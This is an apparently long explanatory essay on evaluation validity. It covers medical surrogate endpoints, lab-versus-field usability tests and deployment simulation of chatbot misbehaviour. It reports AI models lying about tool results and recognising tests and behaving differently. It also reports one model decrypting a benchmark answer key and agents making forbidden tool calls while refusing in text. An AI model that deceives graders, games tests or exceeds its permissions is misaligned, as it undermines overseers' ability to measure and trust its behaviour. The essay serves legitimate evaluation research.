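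Progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed progression, then withdrew the approval after later studies found no effect on survival. The type of drug can matter as much as the disease. Checkpoint inhibitors act on tumours differently from chemotherapy, so DeMets and colleagues warn that what researchers know about tumour shrinkage as a surrogate in chemotherapy trials "cannot be assumed to hold" for these newer drugs.

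The marker example shows why. Suppose researchers have tested twenty drugs of an older class, all of which act only by removing the marker. Each lowers the risk of death by exactly 8 points times the share of patients it clears, so a drug that clears 10% of patients lowers the risk by 0.8 points and one that clears 30% lowers it by 2.4. The twenty trials lie on a straight line on a graph, and the trial-level measure is a perfect 1. Then a drug of a new class clears 30% of patients but also directly adds 4 points to the risk of death. The line predicts, with hardly any margin of error, that deaths will fall from 6% to 3.6%, but they rise to 7.6%.

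More trials of the older drugs would not have helped, because none of those drugs had the harmful effect. Knowing how the new drug works might have helped, and a trial that counted deaths would have. Anyone who validated a text score on one generation of AI models and then relied on it for the next would face the same difficulty. In medicine, DeMets and colleagues recommend combining the pooled analysis of past trials with a detailed understanding of the disease and of all the drug's effects, intended or not. Where that is lacking, they want the decisive trials to measure directly how patients feel, function or survive.

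## What usability studies found when they compared the laboratory with the field

Usability researchers have long argued over a question similar to the drug regulators'. They watch people use a product and list its usability problems, which are features of the design that confuse users, slow them down or lead them into mistakes. A laboratory worked well enough for testing desktop software, because sitting at a desk there is much like sitting at one in an office. Researchers were less certain that it would work for handheld computers, which people use while they walk, talk and carry things. Many came to assume that mobile devices needed testing in the field, but few acted on that assumption. Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues (2004), in *Is it Worth the Hassle?*, cite a survey in which 71% of mobile evaluations took place in laboratories and 19% in the field.

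### Twelve nurses and a handheld patient record

Kjeldskov and colleagues tried out the assumption on MobileWARD, a patient record for a handheld computer. It listed the patients who needed their temperature, pulse or blood pressure taken, and nurses entered the readings after scanning the barcode on the patient's wristband. The screen also changed by itself when a nurse walked into another room. (In the prototype, a researcher with a second handheld triggered these changes.)

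Six nurses used MobileWARD in a laboratory with two rooms, which were joined by a hallway and furnished with beds and tables. Three students played the patients. Each nurse spent 20 to 40 minutes working through tasks from a hospital's morning routine while thinking aloud. Six other nurses used the system on their real morning round at the Hospital of Frederikshavn in Denmark. They had no assigned tasks, and a researcher asked questions only in the hallway. These sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

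Two teams of evaluators then watched the video from both settings, listed the problems, graded them by severity and merged their lists.

| Severity | All problems | Laboratory | Hospital | Laboratory only | Hospital only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Serious | 19 | 18 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Cosmetic | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 36 | 23 | 14 | 1 |

The laboratory test took 34 person-hours and the hospital test took 65. The hospital sessions were shorter, but the test took longer overall because of planning, travel, setting up portable recording equipment and loading MobileWARD with real data. With about half the effort, testing in the mock ward found 22 of the 23 problems found in the hospital. Kjeldskov and colleagues concluded that testing in the field added very little, at least where researchers can build a realistic laboratory.

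The laboratory sessions revealed more problems partly because of how the researchers ran them. None of the hospital nurses opened the note-taking function, so the hospital sessions could not reveal any problems with it. The laboratory nurses also had more time with the device. Only they chose to use its pen, and most of them struggled to find somewhere to put it between tasks.

The one problem found only in the hospital was that some nurses were unsure whether the system had correctly saved what they entered. *Studying Usability in Sitro* (Kjeldskov and Skov, 2007) adds that nurses sometimes took a patient's readings, did other work, forgot the figures before entering them and went back to measure again. In the mock ward, several nurses remarked that the setting was artificial and accuracy unnecessary, and they occasionally entered wrong figures. The nurses' uncertainty about saved data counts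 as only one of the 37 problems, but it may well have been the most important finding, because a patient record exists to hold correct readings.

### Other comparisons and why they disagree

Ten years later, Kjeldskov and Skov (2014), in *Was it Worth the Hassle?*, reviewed 153 publications that cited the hospital study. Sixteen of them compared the laboratory and the field directly, and their results conflict.

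Anne Kaikkonen, a user researcher at Nokia, and her colleagues got the result most similar to the hospital one, with many more people. In 2005 they tested a phone application for transferring files with 20 people in a laboratory and 20 in a city centre at rush hour. Both groups ran into the same problems, according to the abstract in UXPA Journal's *Articles by Anne Kaikkonen*, which concludes that a laboratory seems sufficient for studying the interface and navigation.

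Duh, Tan and Chen (2006), in *Usability evaluation for mobile device*, worried that conventional tests cannot uncover problems in every situation where people use a phone. They tested one group at a table and another on a train, and found problems on the train that had not appeared at the table. Nielsen and colleagues, also in 2006, replied to the hospital study that field testing was definitely "worth the hassle". They tested apprentices at a technical school, some at a table and others in a warehouse. They found significantly more problems in the warehouse, including some with mental load that never came up at the table.

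But the warehouse belonged to the school, and the researchers had chosen it because it resembled a real workplace. In their review, Kjeldskov and Skov object that this "field" was a simulation, rather like their own mock ward. If they are right, the two studies hardly conflict, because Nielsen and colleagues found that testing in a simulated setting reveals more than testing at a bare table, while Kjeldskov and colleagues found that moving from a simulated setting to a hospital reveals little more.

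In *Exploring multimodality in the laboratory and the field*, Baillie and Schatz tested a mobile application that combined several ways of interacting with it. Users rated it higher in the field than in the laboratory for effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. This is a level gap in which the application looked worse in the laboratory than in use. The field was the area just outside the researchers' own building.

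Other teams used a shop, a sports stadium or a city street as the field. Khanum and Trivedi built two laboratories in a school and called the sessions in one of them field tests. Studies have since included remote tests, where researcher and user are in different places. In *Extra-laboratorial usability tests* (2019), Sauer, Sonderegger and colleagues compared remote and field tests with laboratory tests in three experiments, on a website, a simulated phone and a working smartphone.

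Small samples also make the laboratory and the field harder to compare. A test with six users will miss a problem that affects one user in ten 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If researchers ran that test twice in the same room, there is about a 50% chance that exactly one of the tests would reveal the problem. With 20 users in each test, that chance falls to about 21%. Two lists of problems from six nurses each would therefore differ somewhat even if the hospital and the laboratory were identical. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 36 to 23, but it could easily explain why a single rare problem appears on one list and not the other. Kaikkonen and colleagues similarly noted that six users may be enough to test a product, but comparing two ways of testing takes more users.

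None of the sixteen teams repeated the hospital study to see whether its result held. Each changed the product, the users or the settings, and usually all three. Kjeldskov and Skov blame a discipline that rewards novelty. Their review is limited to work that cited their 2004 paper, but the lack of replication among these direct replies is still striking.

The studies agree better about time, with field tests taking longer. The hospital test took 1.9 times as many hours as the laboratory test, Kaikkonen's field tests took twice as long as her laboratory tests, and Jambon and colleagues reported that theirs took almost three times as long.

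### A ship simulator as a halfway condition

The 2007 paper uses the term "in sitro" for controlled tests in settings like the mock ward, where researchers simulate part of the real environment. The term blends *in situ* (in its original place) with *in vitro* (in glass). For AI models, deployment simulation also falls between the laboratory and the field. It replays real past conversations and has a new model write the next reply.

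One of the paper's two cases reuses the hospital study, with the same nurses and the same 37 problems, so it adds no independent evidence. The other concerns the Maritime Communicator, a prototype handheld system for the crews of container ships. When a large ship leaves port, the captain on the bridge has to tell officers at the bow and stern when to release each mooring line. A line that wraps around the propeller can leave the ship unable to steer. The prototype replaced the crew's walkie-talkie conversations with text commands and a diagram of the lines.

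The system could not be tested safely on a real departure. Instead, three pairs of trained sailors used it at desks in an ordinary laboratory, where the captain had a cardboard model of the ship and its controls. Three other pairs used it in a ship simulator at a maritime academy, with the captain on a full mock bridge. The simulator recreated a departure from Felixstowe in difficult weather and traffic.

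Testing at the desks revealed 40 of the 53 problems and testing in the simulator revealed 36, with fewer than half appearing in both. But the simulator tests revealed all eight critical problems, and the desk tests only six. One of the two found only in the simulator was the lack of any way to cancel a command. Captains in the simulator needed to take commands back and had to find another way of telling the crew, but this need never arose at the desks.

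Eight against six is weak evidence with only six sailors in each setting, and nobody knows what a real ship would have revealed. Still, the captains took the simulated departure seriously and never deliberately entered false data, whereas some nurses in the mock ward did. Kjeldskov and Skov think this was probably because people were already used to treating the simulator seriously. The mock ward had beds, patients and thermometers, but recording the wrong blood pressure there could not hurt anyone. Simulated users of AI systems have a similar limitation, since bad advice cannot harm the health of a language model playing a patient.

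Wang (2012), in *What is good enough for mobile system evaluation*, also recreated a natural setting in a laboratory and found more problems there than in the field. Wang recommends laboratory tests for working out design details and field tests for seeing how people naturally behave. Wang also warns that a different pool of users might change the results.

### Why a count of problems is a weak yardstick

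Most of these comparisons are based on the number of problems found in each setting, which is not a very good proxy for how well the product would serve people.

The hospital study shows one reason. MobileWARD sometimes changed the screen by itself, which confused all six nurses in the hospital but only one of six in the laboratory. The problem counts once in each setting's total, so the totals don't reflect this difference. A designer who had seen only the laboratory results might reasonably have left the feature alone, since five of the six nurses had coped with it. Kjeldskov and colleagues suspect that nurses at work disliked losing control over a tool they relied on for patients' safety.

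The laboratory's longer list may also contain false alarms. People who have to think aloud in front of a camera may have trouble with, or remark on, things that would never bother them at work. If ten of the laboratory's 14 extra problems were false alarms, it would have found 26 real problems to the hospital's 23. Kjeldskov and colleagues raise this possibility but say they cannot confirm or rule it out from their data.

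Problem counts are also subject to the evaluator effect, in which experts who watch the same sessions list different problems. If two evaluators each list 20 problems and have 12 in common, their merged list has 28, which is 40% more than either found alone, though neither the product nor the setting has changed. In the hospital study, the same two teams judged both settings, which makes the comparison fairer. But they settled their differences by discussion, and the paper does not report a figure for how far they agreed beforehand. The totals also depend on the evaluators' judgement of whether two complaints are one problem or two.

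By 2014 Kjeldskov and Skov had come to think that researchers should stop using usability problems to compare methods, as their own 2004 study had done. Buyers of AI systems also care about how rival products rank, which even a perfect count of one product's problems would leave out. The hospital study tested only one product, so it cannot show whether a laboratory would rank two patient record systems in the same order as a hospital would.

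### What a rebuilt setting recovers and what it misses

A realistic laboratory can replace much of the field work needed to find faults in an interface or in the flow of a task. All seven problems related to how MobileWARD responded to its surroundings appeared in both the laboratory and the field, because the mock ward had rooms to walk between. A comparable test of an AI assistant in a clinic would include the clinic's own system prompt, the record system that the assistant writes to, and questions in patients' own words.

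A team has to know which parts of the setting matter, though, and that knowledge comes from the field. The tasks in the mock ward came from an earlier study of a hospital ward, and the simulated departure from Felixstowe copied one that researchers had observed. The 34 person-hours covered only planning and running the evaluation, so a team without this knowledge would need more time to gather it.

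Researchers can be inventive when they know which parts of the context matter. Lumsden and colleagues recreated a city street with recorded traffic noise and obstacles projected onto the floor. Holzinger and colleagues used a much simpler setup to represent an ambulance officer's work, having people sit on an office chair and hold the device without resting their elbows. Both count as simulations of context, which is a good reason to ask what a simulated test contained.

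Laboratory tests can easily leave out interruptions. In a 2005 field experiment, Oulasvirta and colleagues used small wireless cameras to record 28 people, their mobile devices and their surroundings. Participants attended to their devices in bursts of about four seconds, and the results differed from those of earlier laboratory studies. Most people need nearly a minute to read a 200-word answer, which would take about a dozen such bursts. Someone who reads that answer at a quiet desk may well understand it better than someone who reads it while crossing a road.

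The social and physical setting also changes in ways researchers may not anticipate. Rogers and colleagues argued in 2007 that field studies were worth the trouble. They found that even the time of year could significantly affect people's experience of a device. Kaikkonen and colleagues later advised testers to consider who else is present, for instance when someone has to make a phone call.

A short field test reveals little about whether people will adopt a system or keep using it. The nurses in Frederikshavn used MobileWARD for a quarter of an hour with researchers nearby, so the study did not show whether they would have used it every morning for a year or gone back to paper after a week. Streefkerk and colleagues came closer to answering this kind of question by giving 30 police officers a notification system for four months and tracking its use through questionnaires and automatic logs.

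In their review, Kjeldskov and Skov present the police study as a model. They conclude that the real question is "when and how" to go into the field, and admit that the literature has largely left it unanswered. They recommend longer field studies with less control by the researchers. Brown and colleagues argue that field trials cannot be replicated, because social settings vary too much. That makes such trials better for discovering what a laboratory study left out than for showing that one product works better than another.

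## Test prompts that differ from real traffic, and models that recognise a test

Some nurses in the Danish mock ward entered wrong readings because they knew the setting was artificial and accuracy didn't matter. An AI test can go wrong in much the same way if the model recognises it as a test. It can also go wrong if it uses requests that real users seldom make. Both faults lie in the prompts, so a developer can study and partly correct them before anyone uses the new model.

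### Standard bias tests and realistic tasks

Researchers often test language models for bias with short sentences that hardly anybody would type into a chatbot. WinoBias, a benchmark of 3,160 such sentences, includes "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The model has to work out who "he" is. A biased model does better on this sentence than on the same one with "she".

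In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests like this predict bias in writing that people might request. They call the standard tests "trick tests" and the alternative RUTEd, for Realistic Use and Tangible Effects. In the RUTEd tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, short profiles of imaginary product users, and practice paragraphs for people learning English. A program then counted the male and female pronouns in each text.

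The team scored both kinds of test with the same three measures. Skew is the share of male texts minus the share of female texts, averaged over 40 occupations. Neutrality is the average of the absolute values of those differences. Stereotype is the share of texts that match an occupation's usual gender minus the share that don't. Suppose half the occupations are stereotypically male and a model always follows the stereotype, making every engineer a man and every nurse a woman. Its skew is 0 because the differences cancel, but it scores 1, the worst possible, on the other two measures.

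The study covered seven models, three from Meta's Llama-2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM family. Among the Llama-2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three trick tests. The realistic tasks gave nine further comparisons (three tasks times three measures), and it was the least biased in only two of them. A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Because of this ranking disagreement, the trick tests would not have helped a developer choose a model for writing children's stories.

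The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a bias test built on bedtime stories is a poor guide to bias in user profiles. Lum and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own test. They tested only a few models, which are now very old, and wrote the "realistic" prompts themselves because they had little public data on what users type.

Later work supports this. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used bias tests rank the same models differently. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested seven frontier models from 2026 on several tasks and found that any single task gives a misleading picture of a model's bias. All seven models also stereotyped more on the kinds of bias that benchmarks cover least. This may be because developers mostly fix what benchmarks measure, but the correlation alone can't prove it.

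### Forecasting a release from old conversations

AI companies have the data that Lum and colleagues lacked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

Suppose that in January a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts, received a table, and then asked which contract was cheaper over two years. If the random sample includes that last question, the researchers delete everything after it and have the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades each reply against written instructions for every known kind. If it flags 25 replies in 100,000 for hateful content, the researchers forecast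 that same rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, they grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and false claims of having finished a task.

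They compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as in the previous release.

The simulation predicted the direction of real changes more often than the Challenging Prompts did. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

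The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of forecast and result. That is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any method that roughly identifies the common kinds will score highly. GPT-5.4's real rates ran from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. For that model alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Drug regulators face the same problem when a surrogate measure predicts which patients will die but not what a new drug will do.

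### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict rates of misbehaviour better than the last release's rates would, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (P = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, but it most needs to know about the large changes.

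The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by three of the worse ones.

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
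| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model does a sum with its web browser tool and behaves as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. A forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of only about three. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit found it when they later ran the audit on a simulated release of that model. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the fault was fairly common. A sample of this size would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations.

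To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because these prompts matched real traffic exactly, any remaining difference had to come from the environment, meaning the software, settings and tools around the model. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to old and new prompts in the same environment. Old prompts mattered less than expected. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test and real environments, and the researchers suspect a difference in sampling software that they have since removed.

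Tools are harder to simulate, because a search or a file edit depends on a world outside the conversation. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model simulated the tools, and a second model tried to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. Without extra resources for the simulator, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to the network. This result is promising, but it doesn't replace a comparison of rates, because a session that looks real may still lead the new model to behave differently.

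Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, partly because OpenAI changes system prompts and other settings between releases. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, more than a month after the release. They looked at the results the next day. They therefore made the final forecasts before seeing the results, but too late to use them in deciding on the release. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured the simulation. After the corrections, the simulation still beat rate estimates from the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but they no longer treat that result as confirmation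 of their hypothesis.

Deployment simulation still grades text. Even the "real" rates are counts of replies that GPT-5 Thinking flagged, so if it misjudges some kind of reply, the error will affect the rates both before and after release. Nobody checked whether users believed the false facts or came to depend on the chatbot. But deployment simulation and the Challenging Prompts both grade a model's text responses to written conversations, and they differ mainly in which conversations they use. Comparing them therefore shows that part of the gap between test scores and real behaviour comes from the choice of prompts rather than the use of text. A developer can narrow that part without a field trial.

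### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside auditors can't read ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from the WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

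*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. An auditor could use such forecasts to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to certify that a rate is below some limit. Most auditors can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and made the forecasts for concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

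WildChat predicted faults involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, much less accurately than other faults. Its raw errors were about 37 times as large, though the exact figure means little because such ratios become very large when a forecast is close to zero. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People now use these models for work that hardly existed in 2023.

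Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, which suggests that artificial tests can rank models much as real prompts do. But neither method measures real outcomes, and the agreement may only mean that both pick up general quality, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. GPT-5.4 was also judging models from its own developer, OpenAI. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

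### Telling a test from real use

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separately measures two kinds of evaluation awareness. "Prompted" awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use when asked. "Unprompted" awareness is when a model mentions in its reasoning or answer, without being asked, that it may be in a test.

Williams and colleagues measured both in GPT-5.2. For prompted awareness, a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 labelled each transcript as a test or a real conversation. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will check or grade its work.

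| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (school mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

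Across all the ordinary tests, including two private ones, the model correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts. It usually relied on crude clues, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with homework.

The simulated conversations look real largely because everything except the last reply is real. Their low rates are therefore not very surprising, but they do show that the new reply and the rebuilt environment didn't give the test away. Nearly all of the 26.80% figure comes from one large dataset about sabotaging a safety test. On most of the other scheming tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in fewer than 5% of runs.

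Models find tests harder to spot in a more varied collection of transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, so models are likely to get better at recognising tests.

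Li and colleagues also found that replacing the end of a conversation doesn't remove every trace of the model that wrote the rest. Models rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the difference remained after a new model had rewritten parts of the last nine messages. An auditor who tests a Claude model on WildChat gives it a history that ChatGPT wrote, and the model might recognise the test from that mismatch.

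### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. A mathematics question, for instance, has the same right answer in a test as in ordinary use, so GPT-5.2 would probably answer it the same way in both unless it deliberately underperformed in the test. Recognition is more worrying in safety tests, where a model that recognises the test may refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have fulfilled.

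The simplest evidence compares runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises a study by the company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute. The model mentioned being tested in 3% to 6% of runs on safety benchmarks, and in those runs it refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even if the remarks caused the whole difference, they would raise the overall refusal rate by at most about one percentage point (0.06 × 18). Voiced awareness therefore can't explain a large gap between ordinary refusal tests and real use, though awareness that a model doesn't voice might.

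The comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because blatantly harmful prompts tend to produce both more refusals and more remarks about tests. Suppose a model refuses a blatant prompt 90% of the time and an ambiguous one 30% of the time, whether or not it mentions a test. In 100 runs of each, it mentions a test 20 times on the blatant prompt and 10 times on the ambiguous one. It refuses in 21 of the 30 runs that mention a test (70%) and 99 of the 170 that don't (58%). The 12-point gap comes entirely from the mix of prompts. When the LessWrong post compared runs of the same prompt, the remaining effect varied widely during training.

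Other researchers have tried to change test awareness directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers weakened internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This looks like good evidence that the model had behaved well partly because it detected signs of a test.

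If suppressing the internal features linked to test awareness changes a model's behaviour, the lost awareness may not be the cause, because the same features could also affect the behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for the neurons whose activity rises or falls most when a model remarks on being tested. They held 5,000 of them at their ordinary level. Remarks about tests, which had appeared in 13% to 52% of runs depending on the model and benchmark, fell to 1.4% or less. In the open model QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in runs that had contained no such remarks. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. The team then repeated the experiment but preserved the part of each neuron's output that pushes towards refusal. About half of the lost refusals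 came back, while the remarks stayed rare. So a good part of the fall in refusals came from disrupting the neurons' direct effect on refusal, not from changing the model's belief about whether it was being tested.

A model's answers are also only loosely connected to what it represents internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six open models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of the answers gave no sign of awareness of being tested, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show it. The fact that a model rarely mentions being tested is therefore weak evidence that it has mistaken a test for real use.

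Heidari and colleagues' review found mixed evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that when open reasoning models said they were being tested, this had little causal effect on their behaviour, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it increased refusals in one such model, Kimi K2.5. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models break rules covertly less often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that detecting a test and behaving differently in it do not always occur together.

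The effect can also go in either direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that a model may try to pass a test it recognises, or may help with a harmful request more readily because nothing seems to be at stake. The model's guess about the purpose of the test may matter too, but *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals both when the model suspected a test of its abilities and when it suspected a safety test than when it suspected no test. Recognising a test can also help a model cheat. According to a report by Coleman, cited by Heidari and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard search questions, and decrypted the answer key.

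Current evidence suggests that awareness of being tested probably matters most in tests for scheming, where models often mention it and where changing that awareness has changed their behaviour. It seems to matter much less for ordinary refusals. Doubt about its effect can hinder evaluation whether or not it changes behaviour. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

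### Training towards a test

A developer can also raise a test score by training the model on material that resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models, using a test in which the model faces fictional dilemmas and has a chance to misbehave. Training on cases much like the test raised the score but did not improve the results of separate alignment audits. Training the model to advise people with ethical dilemmas of their own cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Because both kinds of training raised the score, the score alone can't show whether a model has improved in general or only on the test.

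Surrogate endpoints in medicine have the same weakness. The separate audits helped here because the model hadn't been trained to do well on them, but they too examined its behaviour in artificial situations rather than its effects on users.

Training can have this effect even without practice questions. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test, so a search for such remarks would have missed the effect.

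Developers may also accidentally teach models to look out for tests. The LessWrong post traced remarks about being tested through the training of OLMo 3, an open model whose makers publish its intermediate versions and much of its training data. After the first training stage, on general text, only about 1.2% of its reasoning mentioned a test. The next stage trained it on answers written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. In a sample of safety prompts, 21% of those answers mentioned a test, and OLMo 3 learned to do the same. A later stage made these remarks less frequent, but reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on automatically marked tasks, then increased their frequency by about half on average.

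It is harder to train a model for a fresh sample of real conversations than for a fixed list of questions, because the sample changes with every release. The sample offers less protection if the developer also uses the same graders to train the model, since the model may then learn what the graders overlook.

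## When the system acts instead of answering

Replaying real conversations gives a model realistic requests, but the grader still mostly reads what the model writes. Many AI systems now also search a company's files, send emails and change records, so a system can take a harmful action even when its written reply is harmless.

At its simplest, an agent is a language model with access to tools. The developer tells the model each tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. On each turn, the model can write ordinary text, return a tool call in a fixed format, or do both. Ordinary software, rather than the model, carries out the call and sends back the result. The model then makes another call or writes its final reply.

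Suppose a public library's assistant has a tool called waive_fine, which it may use only with a librarian's approval. A borrower asks it to cancel a £12 fine without bothering the staff. The assistant writes "Sorry, only a librarian can waive a fine", but in the same turn it calls waive_fine(account = 4471, amount = 12). The software acts only on tool calls, so it cancels the fine. This is the opposite failure to that of the flight-booking agent, which announces a booking it never made. A grader who saw only the replies would get both cases wrong.

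### Refusals that come with a forbidden call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models refuse a request in text but make the tool call anyway. In February 2026 they tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5) with mock tools from six regulated fields, including finance, education and law. The tools returned invented records containing planted personal details. In most scenarios a user asked for something the rules forbade, often with manipulative framing.

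Each scenario ran under three sets of standing instructions: one neutral, one telling the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and one encouraging it to use tools freely. One program compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions, and another searched the final reply for refusal wording and for the planted details.

A run counts as a "GAP" case if the model makes a forbidden tool call but its final reply refuses the request and reveals none of the planted details. Under the safety-reinforced instructions, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs (roughly 5%), and in all six models. Nearly half came from the legal scenarios, where mentions of privilege and confidentiality readily trigger a written refusal.

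The overall rate of GAP cases can mislead, because a model that never refuses can't produce any. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful. Under the safety-reinforced instructions, that share ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%).

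Some of these cases are less alarming than the library example, because the model may have looked up a record before its final reply, seen what it contained and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the lookup itself breaks the rule. That is fair for a patient's file, but the harm is smaller if nobody sees the result. Models also failed more often by complying outright. In about 23% of the safety-reinforced runs, the model made a forbidden call and put planted details in its reply, which a grader reading only the text could have caught.

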